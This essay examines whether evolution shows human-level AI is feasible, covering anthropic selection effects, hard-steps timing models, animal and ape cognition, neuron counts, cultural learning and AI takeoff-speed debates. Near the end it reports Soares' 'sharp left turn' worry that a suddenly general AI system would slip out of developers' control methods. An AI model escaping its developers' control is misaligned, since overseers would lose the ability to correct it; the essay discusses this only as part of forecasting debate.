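SIA gives premise 2 far more support. If a million planets have life and one in ten produces a civilisation, there are 100,000 civilisations. If one in a thousand does, there are 1,000. Other things being equal, SIA makes the easier hypothesis 100 times as likely as the harder one. The factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence.

No ordinary evidence could overcome odds this large. Even if all the evidence from biology favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still leave odds of about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

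Many people take this as a reason to reject SIA, since it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Bostrom's best-known objection is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. When they plan an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Worse, SIA requires anyone who gives any nonzero initial probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it.

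Yet SSA has its own problem, which is a main reason philosophers keep returning to SIA. The reasoning that made a low room number favour the small group also applies to birth order. Being among the first hundred billion or so people favours hypotheses on which few more people will ever live. This is the doomsday argument, and SIA cancels it just as it cancelled the effect of the room number. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, so he would worry less than most about premise 2.

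SIA favours hypotheses on which there are more observers in our situation, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, late arrivals like us would be rarer, and earlier civilisations might have settled the Earth first. This points to evolution of intermediate difficulty rather than the easiest possible, though still very far from Hard Intelligence.

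A universe could also contain many observers even if some stages of evolution are hard. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, argues that a universe in which life can spread between stars would contain a billion times more civilisations than one in which it can't. By SIA-style reasoning, we probably live in such a universe, where life could originate very rarely and still reach billions of planets. A rare origin of life would matter little to AI, since engineers don't have to create life first. A rare step between simple life and human intelligence would matter more, but SIA still counts against such a step.

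Shulman and Bostrom conclude overall that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument, but this conclusion covers only premise 2. Even if intelligence evolves on every planet with life, proponents of the argument still have to defend premise 3 or 3\*.

### Estimates that count only one planet

Some forecasters use the computation performed over the whole history of life as a cautious estimate of how much it might take to produce AGI. The forum post *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the objection that this estimate is subject to a selection effect. If evolution ran on many planets and produced general intelligence on only a few, a figure for Earth counts the computation used in one successful attempt and omits the computation used in all the failures.

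Multiplying the figure for the Earth by the number of planets probably overcorrects. Suppose intelligence requires three innovations in sequence, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on a given planet. Only one planet in a million gets all three, so a researcher who reran evolution from the beginning would need about a million simulated Earths. A researcher who could recognise each innovation, save it and start the next batch of simulations from there would need about 100 simulated Earths per innovation, or about 300 in all.

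In the discussion of *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the post's author accepts that the computation needed to produce intelligence probably grows more slowly than the number of planets. But the number of planets is unknown and, in an infinite universe, has no limit. If the computation needed keeps growing with that number, however slowly, it has no limit either. Under SSA, then, the computation in Earth's history is not a safe upper bound on the amount needed. Someone who accepts SIA can treat that bound as roughly right, because SIA makes it very unlikely that nearly all planets failed to produce intelligence.

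### What is left now that AI systems are broad

When Chalmers, Shulman and Bostrom were writing, no machine could hold a conversation on a wide range of subjects, and an indirect argument from evolution was one of the few reasons to expect that one would. That argument is now out of date for the abilities today's models have, because the models themselves are better evidence that machines can have them.

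AI research now also provides evidence about the evolution of intelligence. Under the Hard Intelligence hypothesis, workable designs for intelligence are extraordinarily rare, so researchers should have found nothing that worked across many subjects in the decades since the 1950s. Their success is evidence against the hypothesis. The selection effect does not weaken this evidence, because people would have existed to observe AI research even if it had failed.

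It is less clear how strongly the breadth of language models supports the evolutionary argument, because the models learn from text written by humans, whose intelligence evolution had already produced. Their breadth shows that much of human intelligence is easy to reproduce once a species has it and has written a great deal down. It is weaker evidence of how hard that intelligence was to evolve. A machine that became equally broad without any human data would be much better evidence of that. The distinction matters little to engineers, because they already have human text to train on.

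Present systems also support one part of the original argument, that engineers might not need to understand the brain to build intelligence because evolution produced it without such understanding. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, expected to describe features of human thought precisely and then build them into machines. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright tells Mounk that engineers turned out not to need an understanding of the brain.

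Machines still lack some abilities, such as learning a job over months or handling unfamiliar objects. People remain the best proof that these abilities are possible, but they are much weaker evidence that machines will soon have them. The selection effect still applies here, since machines may lack an ability precisely because evolution needed extraordinary luck to find it. Some of these abilities are not unique to people, however. Crows and octopuses also learn from experience and solve unfamiliar problems, and our existence as observers did not depend on those animals.

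## What the history of life shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Because of the selection effect, the human lineage is weak evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. Other lineages on Earth are better evidence, because humans could have existed even if octopuses, for example, had not evolved intelligence. The dates of the main steps towards humans are also useful, since histories that depended on great luck tend to show a recognisable pattern in the timing of their steps.

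### Why repeated evolution is good evidence

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. The standard example is image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times, according to an estimate cited in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). Few biologists therefore consider them improbable.

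Shulman and Bostrom apply much the same reasoning to intelligence as to echolocation. They count clever animals outside the human line as evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even for someone who reasons by the Self-Sampling Assumption.

An animal's abilities are independent evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve only if they evolved after its last common ancestor with humans, the most recent species from which both lineages descend. Any ability that ancestor already had evolved only once, so it counts as a single case.

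### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. *Pull or Push? Octopuses Solve a Puzzle Problem* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016) describes an experiment in which seven octopuses learned to open an L-shaped container of food, then had to get the container through a tight hole in a transparent partition. To do this, they had to pull the container and also either push it or let it go. Once an octopus could do this reliably, the researchers changed the container's starting position, replaced the partition with an opaque one, or varied the position from trial to trial. Every octopus passed every stage. Each change slowed them down at first, but they soon recovered, which suggests they had learned more than a fixed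 sequence of movements.

Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite Betty, a captive crow who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows, Betty's species, bend twigs when they make tools, so she may have been adapting a natural habit. That explanation works less well for the crows in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern and colleagues, 2018). Eight crows could see food in a box but had only pieces too short to reach it. Four of them fitted pieces together into a longer tool without being shown how.

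Elephants are closer relatives, and our last common ancestor with them lived about 100 million years ago. In *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task* (2011), Plotnik and colleagues put food on a table that moved only if two elephants pulled both ends of a rope at once. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out and neither got anything. Elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner who was released late. They also tended not to pull when the partner was present but could not reach its end of the rope, so they were responding to more than the sight of another elephant.

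These animals are evidence against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to fairly capable brains. Octopuses are the strongest case because the ancestor they share with us had so little brain to pass on. Elephants are the weakest case because the ancestor they share with us already had a mammal's brain.

### How birds and mammals build their forebrains

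Crows and people might behave alike because they inherited the same brain circuits from their common ancestor. In mammals, much of the brain's complex processing happens in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Most of a bird's pallium, the corresponding upper part of the forebrain, consists of clusters of neurons instead. Anatomists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits or evolved them separately. Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 compared the cells in detail.

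Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked how neurons develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Chicks and mice have circuits that process sensory information in similar ways, but the neurons in them form in different parts of the embryo's brain and at different times. Their patterns of gene activity also diverge early. The researchers concluded that the two lineages evolved similar circuits independently.

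The other two studies found more similarities across species. Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. All three had mostly the same types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, whereas many of the excitatory neurons had diverged. Hecker and colleagues looked at enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active, and also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species. Excitatory neurons varied, but those in one region of the chicken's pallium resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

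Birds and mammals therefore seem to have started with many of the same parts but evolved some important circuits separately. These studies don't explain how a crow builds a tool, because the birds studied were chickens and the circuits that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced handle the senses.

### What convergence leaves open

An ancestor can pass on a lucky innovation that has no visible effect until much later. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which were already present in the common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some equally obscure feature of the octopus–human ancestor may have made intelligence possible in both lineages. Neurons are the obvious candidate. Some biologists think comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would suggest that evolving them took less luck, but others dispute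 this.

The animals' abilities may also be of a kind that doesn't lead to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare these abilities to a chess program, which gives programmers little to build on for other tasks.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it would be if humans had left other species alone. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If technological species usually do this, most of them will be the only one on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

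Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists the possibilities that remain:

- Human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve.
- It is easy to get as far as a crow or an octopus, but very hard to go further.
- The common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

Comparing animals cannot decide between them. The timing of human evolution rules out some versions of the second.

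### Carter's coincidence

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make it too hot for complex life. So intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this needed explaining, because evolution and the ageing of a star are unrelated processes, and one could easily have taken a million times as long as the other.

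If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took about the same time, the match would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet stays habitable. Most planets then never produce it. On the few that do, it has to evolve before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, and it will often evolve fairly late in that period.

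Carter supposed that the evolution of intelligence includes a small number of hard steps, which are innovations expected to take longer to evolve than the planet stays habitable. The origin of life might be one, and the origin of complex cells another.

### Hanson's locks

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson illustrates the idea with a lock-picking contest. Each contestant has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 36 seconds, six minutes, one hour, ten hours and 100 hours to open. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about those who succeed.

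In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The one-hour lock takes about 12 minutes on average, and the ten-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each. A lock that normally took a million years would also take about 14 minutes, because it could open within the hour only by a fluke, and a fluke is about as likely to come early in the available time as late.

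The time left over at the end also averages about 14 minutes. Researchers can use this to estimate the number of hard steps in a lucky history without knowing what the steps were. If there were many, the gaps between them would be short, and so would the time remaining after the last one.

### Counting the steps

Take a single hard step with a constant, very small chance of happening each year. If it happened at some point within a habitable period T, every moment in that period is about equally likely, so the chance that it happened by time t is t/T. With n hard steps, a successful history is like n dates picked at random from the whole period and put in order. The chance that all of them fall before t is

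P = (t/T)ⁿ

If we count from when the Earth became habitable, t is about 4.4 billion years and T is about 5.5 billion. Then t/T is 0.8, and seven hard steps give 0.8⁷, or 21%, so about one in five planets with a seven-step history would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing this early | Average time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 billion years |
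| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.26 billion years |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion | 0.05 billion years |

Four steps fit best, because the Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Seven steps are also quite possible, but a hundred are not. The count depends heavily on how long the Earth is expected to stay habitable. Carter first assumed that it would be habitable for the Sun's full ten billion years, which gave one or two steps. He later used a shorter estimate and raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). In some recent models, land plants survive for as much as another 1.9 billion years, which would lower the best fit to about two steps.

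The formula limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. The dates are compatible with a single step that had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but they count against a history in which evolution needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck, for example in the design of the brain.

### At most one since the chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and the time since then is about 0.14% of the Earth's habitable history so far. If there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that any of the other six also fell within those six million years is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

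Even one improbable evolutionary step might make human-level AI hard to engineer. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a scenario in which a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired one crucial component by luck, after which ordinary selection quickly improved everything around it. Designing that component from scratch might be intractable, so the post recommends copying it from the brain. Its author later called the treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", and engineers have since built systems with considerable breadth without copying a brain. Shulman instead infers from the short interval between that ancestor and humans that AI at the level of a chimpanzee or a mouse might give little warning before AI at the level of a person.

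Carter's model also cannot detect what Hanson calls "try-once" steps, which get only one chance to succeed. Suppose that many kinds of nervous system can evolve, that only one in a million can ever support human-level intelligence, and that whichever appears first takes over. Nearly every planet then gets stuck, but the few that succeed have ordinary timing because they did not spend long waiting for the right kind. The dates therefore cannot rule out that our distant ancestors were very lucky in the kind of nervous system they evolved, a possibility that octopuses and crows also leave open.

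### Estimating the odds from the dates

Carter assumed in his count that there were hard steps. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose four transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each usually takes. The transitions were the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

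They started by assuming that the average wait for a transition could be anything from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with each power of ten equally likely. That assumption alone gives an 18% probability that the waits are short enough for a planet like Earth to have more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Once they accounted for when the transitions happened, and for the fact that observers only see successes, that probability fell to 0.03%.

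Much of this result comes from how likely the researchers assumed enormous waits to be before considering the dates. The dates are good evidence against very short waits, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one a million times longer. If no transition took more than about 16 billion years on average, there would be a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unrealistically low, given how little biologists know about the mechanisms. They also acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse their conclusion.

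Finding that an evolutionary transition happened twice would change estimates of its difficulty far more than finding an earlier fossil. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so it cannot be extremely hard to evolve. But even eukaryotic fossils from three billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of over a trillion years for eukaryotes to evolve.

Engineers can skip the origin of life, complex cells and sex, and the model gives no reason to think that most of the difficulty lies in the last transition.

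### Could there be no hard steps at all?

Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, argue that every supposed hard step may have been likely. People call a step hard mainly because they think it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this.

Evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once may have disappeared. Plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a cell that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had gained photosynthesis in a very similar way, from a different bacterium, only about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

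The first organisms to evolve a trait may also prevent others from evolving it later. Once one group fills a role, newcomers cannot compete, and sometimes the first group destroys the conditions that made it possible. Early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would now ruin the chemistry from which life began. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may likewise have "pulled up the ladder", preventing other species from evolving similar intelligence. They add that tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other animals, so it is unclear which part of human intelligence was supposed to be unlikely to evolve.

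Mills and colleagues explain Carter's coincidence by arguing that humans could not evolve until Earth's environment could support them. People need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably provide that until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. Measured from then, humans did not take long to evolve. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

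Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried allowing for oxygen by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve before oxygen rose, nor intelligence before land vertebrates. This made quick transitions more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still went to rates at which intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. This result again depends heavily on their starting assumption.

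In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson grants that any particular step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that this leaves the overall pattern unexplained. The big changes in the history of life are spaced fairly evenly, the time remaining is about as long as the gaps between them, and we see no sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues agree that the spacing is fairly even. The gaps between the five most popular candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The even spacing is only modest evidence, though, because published lists of hard steps have anywhere from two to ten entries, and some researchers use spacing to help decide which events to include.

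*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two views. The paper keeps the hard steps but adds delays after them, when no further step could happen because the planet was still changing. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to oxygenate the air, for instance, and complex cells took over a billion to lead to large animals. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit drops from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and, more recently, the combination of traits that sets humans apart. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

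Telescopes may help to settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich air, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost no such planets. Oxygen can also form without life, so finding it alongside a gas it normally destroys, such as methane, would be better evidence of life.

### Does selection favour general intelligence?

Watson's 500 million years would be less puzzling if most animals had no use for human-level intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions whether such intelligence is a good survival strategy. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, whereas *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has invented ways to destroy itself. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, or to shelter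 in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and humans are only one. Humans also descend from animals that were alive 450 million years ago. And the mass extinctions affected only animals that could not have understood them, let alone prepared for them, as Klotz partly concedes.

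Klotz's evidence on brain size is more useful. Mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, since they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Yet birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild. A trait can evidently help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so a long-term risk to the species would not stop intelligence from evolving.

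The immediate disadvantages of greater intelligence could stop it from evolving. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that learning benefits animals less if they are likely to die young. But the common octopus is intelligent and usually lives for only a year or two, so a short life does not always prevent intelligence from evolving.

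If the benefits of intelligence rarely outweigh its drawbacks, its rarity in nature is weaker evidence that workable designs are hard to find. Engineers reward AI systems directly for solving problems and can supply the energy they need. To tell whether intelligence is rare because it seldom helps or because it is hard to evolve, biologists would need cases in which greater intelligence would clearly have been a net benefit but still failed to evolve. Such cases are hard to establish because nobody can measure how well an animal that never existed would have done.

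## Evidence from comparing humans with other apes

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six million years ago, yet no other ape practises law or builds aeroplanes as humans do. AI forecasts often rely on some explanation of this difference. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced human breadth, a modest change to an AI system might suddenly do the same. This inference is much weaker if human breadth comes mainly from what people learn from one another, because language models already learn from what people have written.

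### A large primate brain

Elephants and some whales have larger brains than people, so brain size alone can't explain the breadth of human cognition. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her laboratory instead counted neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, reports an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about the number expected for a primate brain of that size.

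Primates pack neurons more densely than rodents do. A brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large in rodents, but only ten or eleven times as large in primates. A rodent brain scaled up to human size would hold about 12 billion neurons.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | Predicted from brain size |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | Predicted from brain size |
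| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion | Estimated from skulls |
| Living humans | 86 billion | Counted |
| African elephant | 257 billion | Counted |

The elephant is evidence that the total number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to cognitive breadth. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that 97.5% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The human cortex has about 16 billion, though *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion.

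Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, but probably not more than every whale. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. Neuron numbers may explain much of the difference between humans and other primates, whose brains follow the same plan, without explaining differences between distantly related groups of mammals.

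A lack of energy may have kept other apes from growing such brains. Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons uses about six kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion more neurons that people have than an orangutan-sized ancestor need an extra 360 kilocalories. Great apes already spend much of the day eating and probably couldn't find that much more food. She suggests that cooking removed this limit by making food quicker to eat and releasing more of its energy. If so, the primate brain may have been suitable for enlargement long before any ape could eat enough to support a larger one.

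### Changes beyond size

A brain with the expected number of neurons may still have them in unusual places or connect them in unusual ways. Much of the argument concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people use for planning and self-control. Gabi and colleagues counted neurons and found that the region's share had not grown in human evolution, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). In contrast, *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats century-old figures that put the region at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees.

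Both findings could be right, since a region can take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons, and anatomists disagree about where the prefrontal cortex ends. *A Brain for Speech* offers the compromise that, in primates generally, the prefrontal cortex grew along with other regions that combine information, while the regions for basic sensation and movement changed less.

Several genetic differences seem to affect how large the brain grows. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* proposes that extra copies of one short stretch of DNA drove brain expansion in monkeys, apes and humans. This remains a hypothesis. Experimental evidence supports a role for ARHGAP11B, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack. In 2020 Heide and colleagues put it into marmoset fetuses, and the monkeys' neocortex grew larger and more folded.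 The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so they could not test its effect on intelligence.

The timing of brain development also matters. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes work on organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which found that one stage of cell division lasts longer in the human cells that give rise to neurons than in the chimpanzee ones. Slight changes in gene regulation could therefore have enlarged the brain by prolonging its growth, without a new design.

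Language is a better candidate for a change in kind. The bundle of fibres that links the main language areas is larger in humans than in chimpanzees and reaches further. People have spent decades teaching apes sign language or symbols. Some apes learned a few hundred signs or symbols, but none came to converse as a three-year-old child does, even those that grew up among people who talked to them. So human breadth requires a brain that can make use of human culture, as well as exposure to that culture.

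### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations for how human cognition differs from that of other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, children should do much better on social tasks but about the same on physical ones, at least before they start school.

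The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and knew people well. In a typical task, an experimenter hid a reward in one of two or three places and the participant pointed to one of them. The tasks took each participant three to five hours in total, over several days.

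| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

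These results fit the second explanation well, but the tie on physical tasks depends heavily on one test. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. In the fourth, which allowed a single attempt to use a stick to get an out-of-reach reward, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded compared with 23% of children. Without that task, the children would have scored 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that people may have a special grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

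The size of the social gap also depends on the demonstration task, which had only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. That would still be a large gap, whereas the two groups tied on the physical tasks overall.

Human experimenters ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the same social tasks found no sign that apes perform differently with a person than with another ape. They also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs are good at following human cues but have far less cognitive breadth than humans, which is a problem for any simple version of the social explanation.

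### What later studies found

Other researchers have since given the battery, or parts of it, to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos did about as well as chimpanzees. More surprisingly, the 18 macaques and baboons that Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* got results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same for ravens.

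The test battery may not be very sensitive, since it cannot distinguish chimpanzees from macaques, which have only about 6.4 billion neurons. Alternatively, monkeys and ravens may be as capable as apes. If the battery is insensitive, the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on physical tasks are weaker evidence that their physical reasoning is the same. The gap in their social scores is more reliable, because an insensitive test would hide a difference rather than create one.

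Chimpanzees also understand other minds better than the table suggests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reviews experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where someone would wrongly expect to find a hidden object, even though the chimpanzees knew it had gone. They seem to differ from humans in the degree of this ability.

Social learning and general intelligence may not be separate alternatives. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans, whose wild relatives are more sociable, solved problems better than Bornean ones, even though both groups lived in similar conditions. A species with more chances to learn from others may evolve better learning abilities of every kind.

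Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to years of learning from other people. But a child's brain also keeps developing for years after age two and a half. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of culture from those of brain development, and nobody could ethically raise children without culture to find out.

### Breadth from accumulated culture

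Tomasello (2007), a psychologist who worked on the battery, argues that learning through other people and collaborating with them, "not more individual brainpower", sets human thought apart. Each generation inherits skills, improves some of them and passes them on, so after enough generations people can do things that no individual could have worked out in a lifetime.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people found plenty to eat. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Their brains were as good as those of the people around them, but they lacked local knowledge.

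A small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much culture accumulates. If each learner has a 90% chance of picking up a skill correctly, the skill lasts for a chain of ten people on average, counting the first. At 95% the chain is 20 people long, and at 99% it is 100. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo cites simulations by Lewis and Laland that support this pattern. This is one way a modest change in the brain could have had enormous effects.

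The timing of human achievements also supports the cultural explanation. Neanderthals probably had about as many neurons as living people, and *Homo sapiens* existed for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed. Most of what people can now do appeared within the last 10,000 years, without brains growing any larger. Larger brains made it possible to accumulate culture, but the rapid gains in human abilities came later.

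### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes humans as evidence that generality can arrive suddenly. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip hand axes and outwit each other. The brains that resulted could also design nuclear power plants, which no ancestor had ever needed to do. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he reasons as follows:

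1. Humans can handle a vast number of subjects that chimpanzees cannot.
2. Natural selection adds new genes slowly, so it had no time to build a separate ability for each subject.
3. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore have opened up many subjects at once.
4. So AI developers may also come across a small change that makes a system far more general.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputes the last step. He argues that chimpanzees were not under selection for doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Evolution also has no foresight, and an individual that passes on knowledge gains little from how it helps distant descendants. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look for usefulness. If generality is useful, Christiano expects them to find weak forms of it early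 and improve it steadily.

In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a commenter named Rohin compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and masters it quickly. The student's progress in algebra looks abrupt only because they had been working on physics. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would have improved more gradually.

Yudkowsky replies that Christiano has explained why evolution took an odd route but hasn't shown that the route for AI will be smooth. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argues, it found a small change with very large effects, so such changes exist. This seems right, but the existence of one such change for a chimpanzee-like brain doesn't show that there is another for a neural network.

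Ngo questions whether developers are so different from evolution. Developers can overlook simple ideas for years, as most of the field did with neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. He gave a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If they neglect one while computing power grows, finding it later could bring a larger jump.

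### Soares and Pope on the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, named the predicted jump the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects an AI system to begin to work well in subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering or physics. His main worry is that developers' methods of controlling it would then fail. He bases the forecast about capability on the human case. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and with machines they soon surpassed every other animal in speed, altitude and the weight they could carry.

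Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans went through such a jump but denies that it is a guide to AI. Most animals learn throughout life, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and only genetic changes persist. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned, which sped up progress enormously because learning is much faster than natural selection.

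Pope estimates that a brain making two small changes a second makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

The figure is only an illustration, because nothing shows that one change in a brain is equivalent to one generation of selection. Pope also exaggerates how completely other animals lose what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, and many songbirds learn their songs. But these traditions accumulate very little, and the argument needs only the weaker claim that humans were the first to keep building on what they inherited.

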